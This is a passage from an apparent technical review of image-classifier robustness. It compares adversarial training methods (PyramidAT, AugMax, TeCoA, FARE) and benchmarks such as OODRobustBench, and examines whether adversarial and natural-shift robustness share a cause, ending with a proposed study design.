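Here s is the width of a block, δ_s holds one change per block and colour, and ε is 6/255. The multiplier m_s is 1 for single pixels, 10 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and 20 for blocks of 32 by 32. A single pixel can therefore change by at most 6 brightness steps on its own, while a 32 by 32 block can change by up to 120.

Herrmann and colleagues train on the sum of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. They also use Dropout, which switches off random units, and they switch off the same units for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The table gives percent accuracies for a base ViT trained only on the usual ImageNet data. "Pixel attack" means the same training with an ordinary budget of 4/255.

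| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 67.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Pixel attack | 80.4 | 68.8 | 30.1 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| PyramidAT | 81.7 | 70.8 | 32.9 | 47.7 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned on larger images | 81.4 | 70.1 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 28.1 |

PyramidAT raises accuracy on every test set, so its relative robustness is positive, but its effective robustness on new photographs is close to zero. Herrmann and colleagues also trained three less accurate ViTs without attacks. A logit line through those three and the ordinary ViT in the first row predicts 69.9% on ImageNetV2 and 34.0% on ObjectNet for a network with PyramidAT's ordinary accuracy, so PyramidAT's effective robustness ρ is about +0.9 points on ImageNetV2 and −1.1 on ObjectNet. The last row of the table supports this estimate, since fine-tuning on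 larger images brought similar gains on ImageNetV2 and bigger ones on ObjectNet, although larger images may themselves help on ObjectNet. On renditions and sketches, the ordinary network gained nothing from its higher accuracy, so PyramidAT's gains of 8 to 9 points there are effective robustness. With extra training data from ImageNet-21K, a PyramidAT model reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R.

The trade-off returns if training treats the clean and attacked versions of an image differently. When Herrmann and colleagues used Dropout only on the clean version, accuracy rose to 52.3% on ImageNet-R but fell to 79.4% on ImageNet and 29.7% on ObjectNet.

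None of these gains shows that the network resists attack. Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern, and they report no accuracy under attack. The pixel-level part of their training attack probably gives the network some resistance, but the effect could be small because half the training loss comes from clean images.

Results from a variant that takes less compute suggest that the gains in accuracy don't depend on resisting attacks. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) replaces the separate attack on each image with a single shared perturbation that is updated throughout training. In one comparison, this raised a ViT's ordinary accuracy by 2.0 points, while a one-step version of PyramidAT raised it by 0.6 and took 37% longer to train. Because one shared perturbation can't be the worst change for every image, the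 method seems to work as a demanding form of data augmentation, and perhaps PyramidAT does too.

### The worst mixture of random edits

AugMax, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, adds an adversary to AugMix. It still edits the three copies of each image at random, but instead of drawing the blending weights at random it uses gradient ascent to find the weights that most raise the loss. Training then minimises

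½ [L(x*, y) + L(x, y)] + λ · JS(x; x̃; x*),

where x is the original image, x* the worst blend and x̃ a random AugMix blend. JS is the same measure of disagreement between predictions that AugMix uses.

For a linear classifier, the worst blend is always one of the four unblended images, so the search would just pick the hardest one, but for a deep network the worst blend can be any mixture of them.

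AugMax improved on earlier methods by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.7 points on ImageNet-C. These gains depended on a new normalisation layer. Like AdvProp, the layer uses separate statistics for clean and augmented images, but it also normalises half of the features separately for each image. Without this layer, AugMax was only slightly better than AugMix.

On ImageNet, AugMax takes about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes about 10 times as long. AugMax is faster than adversarial training partly because its adversary searches over only three numbers (two free mixing weights and the blend with the original), while PGD can change every pixel value. The blends AugMax can produce include almost none of the changes PGD can make, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand a pixel attack.

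### Adding adversarial robustness to CLIP

CLIP starts with high ρ on new photographs but no resistance to adversarial attacks. Researchers have tried to fine-tune it on adversarial images without losing what it already does well. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that standard adversarial training fails because it breaks the match between image and text vectors that zero-shot classification depends on.

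TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the text in the training loop. For each labelled image, PGD looks for a change that makes the image's vector match the wrong class name, and training then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image matches the right name again. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

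where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. The attacked image should get the vector that CLIP originally gave the clean one. If training succeeds, any classifier built from text vectors keeps working.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses AutoAttack to compare these methods with a newer one it introduces. The last column is the average over the 14 datasets other than ImageNet, which include pets, cars, textures and satellite images.

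| Model | ImageNet, under attack | Other 14 datasets, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| FARE | 28.6 | 37.8 |
| The 2026 method, strongest version | 46.2 | 43.7 |

Fine-tuning makes CLIP more resistant to attack, and much of that resistance carries over to other tasks. TeCoA's lead of more than 10 points on ImageNet disappears on the other datasets, which suggests that part of its resistance is specific to the ImageNet class names. Some of the individual results included in the averages are also very weak. On PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images, TeCoA scores 25.8%, about half of what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

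The methods differ more in how much accuracy they lose on clean images. In *Robust CLIP*'s tests on other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was close to the original CLIP's and significantly better than TeCoA's. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that clean accuracy on unseen datasets drops by more than 8% for TeCoA and two other text-guided methods. Its own method, CARE, combines the two approaches. At 4/255 on a large ViT, CARE beats TeCoA by almost 3 points and FARE by nearly 8.

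The balance between clean and robust accuracy also depends on the loss function. The method in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) has 3.4 points less clean accuracy than FARE but 23.8 points more accuracy under attack. Training settings can matter as much as the loss function. In *Robust CLIP*, retraining TeCoA with different settings raised its ImageNet accuracy by 15.7 points on clean images and by 17.4 points under attack at 1/255. Part of the apparent drop in clean accuracy from robust training was therefore due to poor settings.

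These losses don't translate directly into losses under natural shift, because recognising car models or satellite images is a different task from recognising the ImageNet classes in new photographs. There is still some reason for concern, since even fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP slightly lowered its accuracy on natural shifts in Radford and colleagues' tests. TeCoA trains the whole image encoder on labelled images, which could lower CLIP's ρ more. FARE should lower it less, since it trains the encoder to reproduce the original vectors. Comparing clean accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R before and after fine-tuning would settle this for either method.

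Xing and colleagues defend CLIP without retraining it. Their test-time counterattack alters each incoming image before CLIP classifies it. The defence relies on attacked images having unusually stable vectors, and it searches for a small change to the image that pushes its vector away from its current position. The encoder keeps its natural robustness, apart from any harm the extra change does to clean images.

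Such a defence is hard to evaluate. An attacker who runs PGD on plain CLIP ignores the counterattack, which is part of the classifier in use. An attacker who knows about the defence can include the counterattack in every PGD step and look for a change that survives it. A high score against an unaware attacker therefore doesn't show that the counterattack makes CLIP adversarially robust. Showing that would require testing it against an adaptive attack. RobustBench's rules exclude defences that run an optimisation loop inside the classifier, as this one does.

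### Attacks on images that have already shifted

A model that has both kinds of robustness, resisting attacks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and classifying clean ObjectNet pictures well, might still fail when someone attacks an ObjectNet picture. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this combination of attack and distribution shift on 706 models trained to resist attack, using 60,700 evaluations. They took 187 of the models from earlier work and trained the rest themselves.

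Li and colleagues tested each model on shifted images, using the same kind of attack as in its training. For ImageNet, the natural sets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The score for shifted data gives equal weight to the natural sets and to the 15 usual corruptions. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which gives similar results about 32 times faster. On unshifted images, they also ran six attacks that the models had not been trained against, including larger budgets, colour changes and spatial distortions. The losses below are average drops in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

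| Setting | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unfamiliar attacks | Average loss | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 | 71% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 | 43% |

The benchmark's main result is average losses of 18, 31 and 24 points, but these averages combine the effects of unfamiliar attacks and shifted images. The 31-point loss comes mostly from unfamiliar attacks. When only the images shift, ImageNet models lose the most.

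Models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images also tend to have higher robust accuracy on shifted ones. The relationship is close to linear for most shifts, with r² above 0.9, but weaker for noise, fog, reduced contrast and ImageNet-A. One method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, whereas the average CIFAR-10 model lost 9.

Li and colleagues calculated the ceilings in the table by extending these lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images. For example, one of their CIFAR-10 networks has 43.3% robust accuracy on ordinary images and 25.3% on shifted ones, and another has 70.7% and 44.4%. Between the two, each extra point on ordinary images brings about 0.7 points on shifted ones. A line through them reaches 65% on shifted images when accuracy on ordinary images is 100%, close to the published 66%. For ImageNet pictures with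 fog, each extra point on ordinary images brings only about 0.1 points.

The ceiling is uncertain because no network in the fit comes near 100% robust accuracy, and a trend that is straight in the middle of the range may bend towards the end. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines on the logit scale for this reason. At 90% robust accuracy, the straight line through these two networks predicts 58% on shifted images, while a logit line predicts 68% and has no ceiling below 100%. The prediction is therefore better read as a warning about the near future than as a limit on what adversarial training can do. Li and colleagues also describe the returns on shifted data as diminishing, because the most robust networks lose the most points, but a straight line means constant returns. Of these two networks, the more robust one also keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy on shifted data, 63% against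 58%.

The benchmark also confirms that natural robustness alone does not protect a model from attack. Two leading methods for corrupted images, CARD-Deck and PLAT, classify 83.5% and 80.3% of the shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than any adversarially trained network in the benchmark. But the robust accuracy of these two methods is 1.0% and 0.1% on ordinary images, and even lower on shifted ones.

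Combining two networks came closest to having both. The entry called AS joins a robust WideResNet with a ResNet-152. It reaches 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 69.5% under attack and 79.0% on shifted images. The most robust single network scores 93.2%, 70.7% and 76.0%, so the combination gives up 1.2 points under attack for 3.0 on shifted images. By the trend that Li and colleagues fitted to robust networks, the combination's effective robustness is about +2 points. (Half of that score comes from corruptions, so it doesn't show a gain on new photographs.)

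Most other remedies helped little, but larger models and extra training data, real or synthetic, each raised robust accuracy on shifted images by more than expected from the trend. These results suggest that scale could reduce the trade-off.

### Does the cost shrink with data and scale?

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the size of the largest adversarially trained model from about 200 million to 1 billion parameters, and the training set from about 1 million to more than 1 billion images. To make this feasible, they split training into a long first stage on 112 by 112 pixel images with a one-step attack and a short second stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. For a base ViT, the second stage raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under attack by 13.2 points.

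Web images have captions rather than class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues used a fixed, CLIP-style text encoder. The attack is designed to move an image's vector away from its caption's vector, and training brings them back together. The table shows how accuracy changed. "Under attack" means 20-step PGD, and computation is given relative to the first row.

| Model and training data | Computation | Clean | Under attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
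|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 1 | 73.4 | 53.0 | 72% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet | 3 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 73% |
| ViT-L, with ImageNet-21K | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 | 76% |
| ViT-L, with LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 | 77% |
| ViT-H, with DataComp-1B | 53 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 82% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together down the whole table. More varied data helped even without longer training. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, with the number of training images held fixed, added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points of accuracy under attack. Larger models needed the larger datasets. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H was slightly less robust than ViT-L.

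The largest model, ViT-g, reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the best earlier models. It was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it also had 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2.

In absolute terms, adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy much less than it used to, but avoiding the loss takes more data and computation. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in ARES-Bench has 66.1% clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained ViT-g nearly matches the 84.3% of the ordinary large ConvNeXt in that benchmark. However, the ConvNeXt has a fifth as many parameters as ViT-g and learned from about a thousandth as many images. Adversarial training probably still reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 85.4% with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet, and its training set was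 about a third the size of DataComp-1B, which ViT-g was trained on. CLIP and ViT-g differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from adversarial training.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested their models only on ImageNet images, so the models' accuracy under natural shift can only be predicted. If ViT-g lies on the ARES-Bench lines, it should score about 73% on ImageNetV2 and 26% on ObjectNet, far more than the adversarially trained ResNet-50. It might do better than that, because Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's effective robustness to its varied training images, and ViT-g learned from images of the same kind. A positive ρ on ObjectNet, together with 71.0% under AutoAttack, would be strong evidence against the view that the two kinds of robustness conflict. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) takes the same approach further by training an image-text model adversarially from scratch on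 web data, instead of fine-tuning a finished CLIP, so there is no earlier match between images and text to damage.

The best results have since improved more slowly. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on large numbers of generated images and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, half a point more than ViT-g. The gains were already getting smaller with ViT-g, which used 60% more computation than the final version of ViT-H but scored only 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack, with the same clean accuracy.

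Training for larger perturbation budgets still takes a lot of compute, even on small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a record CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is more than ViT-g needed for ImageNet, probably in part because the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is twice the one used for ImageNet. Attacks on such robust networks can also produce images whose original class people can't make out, even with extra time. A model can't fairly be expected to classify those images correctly, so no amount of data should remove all the remaining errors at this budget.

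## Whether the measurements themselves create the gap

Defenders of the one-cause view can accept all the measurements so far and still dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Effective robustness (ρ) depends on a fitted line and on which test set is treated as the ordinary one. Accuracy under attack depends on the attack's budget, and every study covers only some models and some shifts. Different choices might have made the two kinds of robustness look more alike.

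### The shape of the line

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so the line has to predict shifted accuracy in a range with few modern standard models. In Taori and colleagues' table of accuracies, only seven standard models score between 55% and 68% on ImageNet, including AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet. If the line is wrong in this range, ρ will be wrong too.

We can test how much the shape matters by fitting two lines to seven ordinary networks from ARES-Bench, one on plain percentages and one on the logit scale, and extending both to 66.1%, the ImageNet accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The seven networks are VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, the base ViT and Swin, and the large XCiT and ConvNeXt, with ImageNet accuracies between 72% and 84%.

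| Test set | Measured accuracy | Expected, plain line | ρ | Expected, logit line | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 51.3 | +1.7 | 52.5 | +0.5 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 5.3 | +3.8 | 9.7 | −0.6 |

On ObjectNet the sign changes, so someone using plain percentages could report a gain of almost 4 points. But the line fitted to plain percentages can't be right for ObjectNet, because it reaches zero at an ordinary accuracy of 61.5% and predicts −5.7% for a network like AlexNet, whose ordinary accuracy is 56.5%.

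That doesn't prove the logit line is right. One NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper doubted that the line was the best way to control for accuracy, and asked what to do if a future test set didn't fit it. Another reviewer thought this was a valid point, but replied that the line predicts very well on every test set except ImageNet-A, and that a bad fit might help identify interesting new test sets.

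Comparing models within the low range of ordinary accuracy requires no long extrapolation. Six of the seven weak standard models have a readable value of ρ on ImageNetV2, between −0.37 and +0.98. Seven adversarially trained networks in the same accuracy range have values between −0.45 and +0.58. If the line obscured a benefit of adversarial training, the weak standard models should have clearly lower values than the adversarially trained ones, but they don't.

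The objection is much stronger on ImageNet-A. The adversarially trained large ConvNeXt scores 78.1% on ImageNet and 14.1% on ImageNet-A. Suppose a network as weak as AlexNet would score 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing. A logit line from that point to the ordinary large ConvNeXt (84.3% and 41.3%) predicts 14.5% for the adversarially trained model, so ρ is −0.4. If the line starts instead at the ordinary ResNet-152 (78.2% and 6.4%), just past the bend, it predicts 6.2% and ρ is +7.9.

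Taori and colleagues fit separate lines on the two sides of the bend, which is closer to the second calculation. But the bend comes from filtering the test set against a ResNet-50, and networks differ in how many of the ResNet-50's mistakes they share. In the RoZ results of Wang, Jia and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-101 scores 2.7% on ImageNet-A and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other. So neither value of ρ is good evidence. An unfiltered version of the test set, or a version filtered against a ViT, would show how much of the +7.9 comes from the choice of network.

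For the other test sets, researchers can avoid using the line by training ordinary networks on fewer images, to lower their accuracy to that of the adversarially trained networks, and then comparing the two directly. This should work on ImageNetV2, because the networks that Taori and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet stayed on the line there. On ObjectNet, the comparison could also show whether the small deficits in ARES-Bench are real.

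### Which test set counts as ordinary

ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure of a model's general ability only if the model learned from similar images. CLIP learned from captioned web images. If its ImageNet accuracy understates its ability, the line predicts too low an accuracy for it under a shift, and ρ is too high.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ordinary test set can change which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line lay above the ImageNet models' line over most of the range. When they plotted the same results against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models' line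 was mostly higher. Each group looked more robust when the ordinary test set came from the same source as the other group's training data.

Their remedy is to use both test sets at once:

1. Make an ordinary test set for each training source. YFCC and LAION have captions instead of class labels, so a program searches the tags or captions for ImageNet class names and keeps an image only if exactly one class matches.
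2. Train models on each source, on fractions of it, and on mixtures of the two, so that the two ordinary accuracies vary separately.
3. Fit a plane to all the models on the logit scale:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary test sets. Effective robustness is still the measured accuracy minus β.

In an invented example, both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.4. An ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on web photographs, while a web-trained model scores 50% and 65%. The plane predicts that under the shift the ImageNet model will score 45.5% and the web-trained model 47.7%. Suppose every model scores exactly what the plane predicts, and the logits of the two ordinary accuracies differ by the same amount for every ImageNet model. A line fitted to the ImageNet models alone would then predict 26.4% under the shift for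 the web-trained model, based on its 50% ImageNet accuracy. The web-trained model's ρ would be +21 points measured from that line and zero measured from the plane.

The table gives Shi and colleagues' results, in points of ρ, for 14 small CLIP models trained on samples of LAION. The last two columns are for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP that was trained on the full LAION-400M and was not used in the fit.

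| Test set | Small models, ImageNet only | Small models, both test sets | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.42 | −0.03 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 | +6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | +5.96 | 0.00 | +22.59 | +1.30 |

Shi and colleagues fitted the single line to all the models together, which puts the small models 5.96 points above it and the ImageNet models 5.05 points below, so the small models' full advantage is 11 points. Using both test sets removes that gap entirely and shrinks the gap for the YFCC models from 4.2 points to 0.7. The plane also predicts much better than the line, with r² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98 for the models involving LAION.

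OpenCLIP still has a gain of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, and SLIP, which adds training on images alone to CLIP's method, still has an average gain of 5.0 points on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP because its edited training images may amount to a different training distribution. They conclude that ordinary CLIP models have no gain in effective robustness.

This conclusion is too strong, at least if robustness means doing well on unfamiliar data for whatever reason. Accuracy on web photographs is a result of training on web photographs, so holding it constant removes part of the benefit that Fang and colleagues attributed to varied data. The good fit shows that accuracy on web images predicts the advantage, but the advantage is still just as useful to someone who has to label ObjectNet pictures.

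Defenders of the one-cause view can use this method to argue that CLIP does well under natural shift because it was trained on more kinds of images, not because it relies less on shortcuts, so its collapse under attack is no surprise. But if they argue this, they can't also cite CLIP's success under natural shift as support for their view. The objection doesn't affect the evidence on adversarially trained networks, because most of them were trained on the same ImageNet images as the standard models they are compared with. Shi and colleagues do not intend their measure to replace the usual one when models share training data.

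The method requires known training data, so nobody can apply it properly to OpenAI's CLIP. It also assumes that the two ordinary test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones. A better test of the familiarity argument would use photographs of a kind rare in both ImageNet and the web collection. If web-trained models still scored above the plane, familiarity alone would not explain their scores, and attacking the same models would be a fair test of the one-cause view.

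### Budgets at which every model fails

If every undefended model scores zero under attack, accuracy under attack can't correlate with anything among them. All six CLIP models in RoZ have 0% accuracy under the iterated attack BIM at 8/255, but they still differ in the size of the smallest change that fools them. The table gives the median size found by DeepFool, in brightness steps of 1/255. The last two ResNets are enlarged versions of the ResNet-50.

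| CLIP model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | BIM, 8/255 | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3 | 44.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 43.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.9 | 53.5 | 0 | 0.23 |

Among the four ResNets, models with higher accuracy on ObjectNet have a larger median distance to the nearest error, as the one-cause view predicts. Testing at 8/255 could not have revealed this pattern. It supports the view only weakly, because ordinary accuracy rises in the same order and misclassified images may again be lowering the medians of the less accurate models. Architecture also affects the distance more than ObjectNet accuracy does. ViT-B/32 is about as accurate on ObjectNet as ResNet-101, but its median distance is more than twice as large.

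A plot of accuracy against budget would avoid the problem. Let A(ε) be the share of images that a model classifies correctly and whose nearest error is more than ε away. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero, and the area under it is the average distance to the nearest error, counting misclassified images as zero. Suppose two models both start at 76%, and accuracy halves with every 0.2 steps of budget for the first and every 0.4 steps for the second. They score 32% and 49% with a budget of a quarter of a step, and 2% and 13% with one full step. At 8 steps both score almost zero, although the second model's average distance to the nearest error is twice the first's.

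Floor effects can't explain the results in Taori and colleagues' testbed. Two of their four attacks were very weak, and the standard models' average accuracy under attack ranged from about 15% to 37%. That left plenty of room for a correlation with ImageNetV2, but they found none. The objection applies mainly to CLIP and AugMix, whose accuracy was close to zero under the strong attacks. It could mean that such models are slightly harder to fool than ordinary ones, but hardly that they are secure. In an image file that stores whole brightness steps, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step, so the differences in the table matter more to theories of why attacks work than to defending a system.

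To settle the question, someone would have to plot these curves for CLIP models, AugMix models and ordinary networks, using only images that all of them classify correctly. Higher curves at small budgets for the more naturally robust models would support the one-cause view.

### Comparing models or changing one

Correlations across a collection of models depend on which models are in it. Among all of Taori and colleagues' non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out the models trained on attacks or on extra data. The near-zero correlations between resistance to attack and natural robustness may also reflect the mix of models.

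In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) show how misleading such a comparison can be. They examined more than 200 ImageNet classifiers and called one robust if it had at least 75% ordinary accuracy and kept at least 90% of it under shift. Only CLIP's large ViT and two Google models, ALIGN and BASIC, met this standard on natural shifts. These three were also the only models that combined training on matched images and text, roughly 400 million or more noisy examples, a large network, and enough training to reach high accuracy.

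The last of these properties is almost part of the definition, since a model needs 75% accuracy to qualify. The other three always occur together in the robust models, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Feuer and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the promise of training on images and text. In the same year, Fang and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that adding captions to ImageNet training had no effect on effective robustness. When a comparison like the first disagrees with a controlled experiment about a cause, the experiment deserves more weight.

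Liu and colleagues' paired networks already provide such an experiment for adversarial training, which answers the objection for its effect on natural robustness.

There is less evidence in the other direction. AugMix is a single change to training, but its results under strong attacks come only from small images. CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in many ways, and Feuer and colleagues explicitly left adversarial robustness out of their analysis. Fang and colleagues' paired models differ in one factor at a time, so attacking them would help. If networks trained on more varied photographs kept more accuracy under attacks with small perturbation budgets than equally accurate networks trained on ImageNet, that would be the first direct support for the one-cause view from models that do well on new photographs.

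### A few shifts, each at one strength

Each natural test set also measures a shift at only one strength, so adversarial training might help with milder or stronger versions that nobody has tested. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of shift strength using handwritten digits with ten levels of Gaussian noise, from a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The networks were trained on clean and slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve performance on new data.

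A small increase in noise greatly widened the gap between two training methods. At a noise level of 0.32, ResNet-50s with ordinary training scored 97.4%, and those trained with an added penalty called spectral decoupling scored 97.8%. At 0.48, the scores were 54.8% and 76.5%. Testing only at the milder level would have shown almost no difference between the methods. Li and colleagues also found that when a mild shift is of a kind that was rare in CLIP's training data, CLIP models adapted to a new task can lose far more accuracy than networks trained from scratch.

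These are small synthetic image sets, and the experiments described here include no attacks, so they show only that the objection is plausible. The existing results on photographs don't fit it well. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses about 13 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a mild shift, and 58 on ObjectNet, yet adversarially trained networks have a ρ near zero on both. For the one-cause view to hold, shift strength would have to matter somewhere between these two levels but not at either of them.

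Averages can also hide differences between shifts. Feuer and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on attacks and noise keeps 38.8% of its ordinary accuracy under natural shifts, while AlexNet keeps 32.4%, although AlexNet is more accurate on ImageNet. In Taori and colleagues' table, what appears to be the same ResNet-50 has a ρ of only +0.2 on ImageNetV2. Feuer and colleagues count sketches and clip art as natural shifts, so the ResNet-50's advantage may come from these renditions, on which adversarial training was already known to help.

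For this reason, one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether particular synthetic shifts predict natural robustness even if the average does not. Taori and colleagues' paper includes this analysis. Among their non-standard models, effective robustness to all the corruptions together has a correlation of 0.25 with ρ on ImageNetV2 and 0.06 with ρ on ObjectNet. (The earlier figures differ slightly because they come from separate plots in the paper.) For brightening alone, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.48, and for stronger colours they are 0.55 and 0.43.

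This evidence gives the one-cause view little support. The correlations for brightening come from images saved as JPEG files. When Taori and colleagues brightened the images in memory, without the extra compression, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11, so the compression accounts for much of the apparent link. And none of the four attacks, taken separately, predicts robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

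The narrow range of natural shifts remains a weakness. A second reviewer wanted evidence from beyond ImageNet, and a third pointed out that the natural sets omit some of the changes found in real photographs, such as night scenes and bad weather. Adding those might widen the gap, since adversarially trained models already do badly on simulated fog. Testing on photographs of the same objects in increasingly thick fog or from increasingly unusual angles would show whether ρ stays near zero as a shift becomes stronger.

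### A study that would answer all five objections

No single change to the existing benchmarks would meet every objection, but one experiment of moderate size could:

1. Assemble two labelled training sets of the same size and with the same classes, one from ImageNet and one from varied web photographs.
2. On each set, train a ResNet-50 and a base ViT in four ways: ordinarily, with AugMix, and adversarially at 1/255 and at 4/255. With three random starts for each combination, this makes 48 networks.
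3. Train 16 more ordinary networks, one of each architecture on a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of each training set. These cover the low accuracies where standard models are now scarce.
4. Hold out ordinary test images from both sources and have people check the labels.
5. Take new photographs of objects in these classes, changing the viewpoint, lighting and background separately, each in five steps of increasing strength. Use at least 10,000 photographs per step, and don't let any network decide which ones to keep.
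6. Run AutoAttack on every network at budgets from a sixteenth of a brightness step to 8 steps, and plot the whole curve.
7. Publish the planned comparisons and each view's predictions before testing any network.

The study would mainly compare networks that differ only in training method. The researchers would then compare each adversarially trained network with an equally accurate ordinary one on both held-out sets, which requires little or no extrapolation. With 10,000 photographs, the measured accuracy of two equally good networks can differ by up to about 1.4 percentage points by chance, or less if they mostly make the same mistakes. The study could therefore detect a gain of 2 points but not half a point.

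The one-cause view predicts that the adversarially trained networks will beat equally accurate ordinary ones at most strengths of all three shifts. It also predicts that if the web-trained networks handle the new photographs better than equally accurate ImageNet networks, they will keep more accuracy at small attack budgets. If both predictions failed, none of the five objections could explain the failure. A loss that grew as the background changed more would favour the conflict view. Gains under only some of the shifts would favour the view that the effect depends on the shift.
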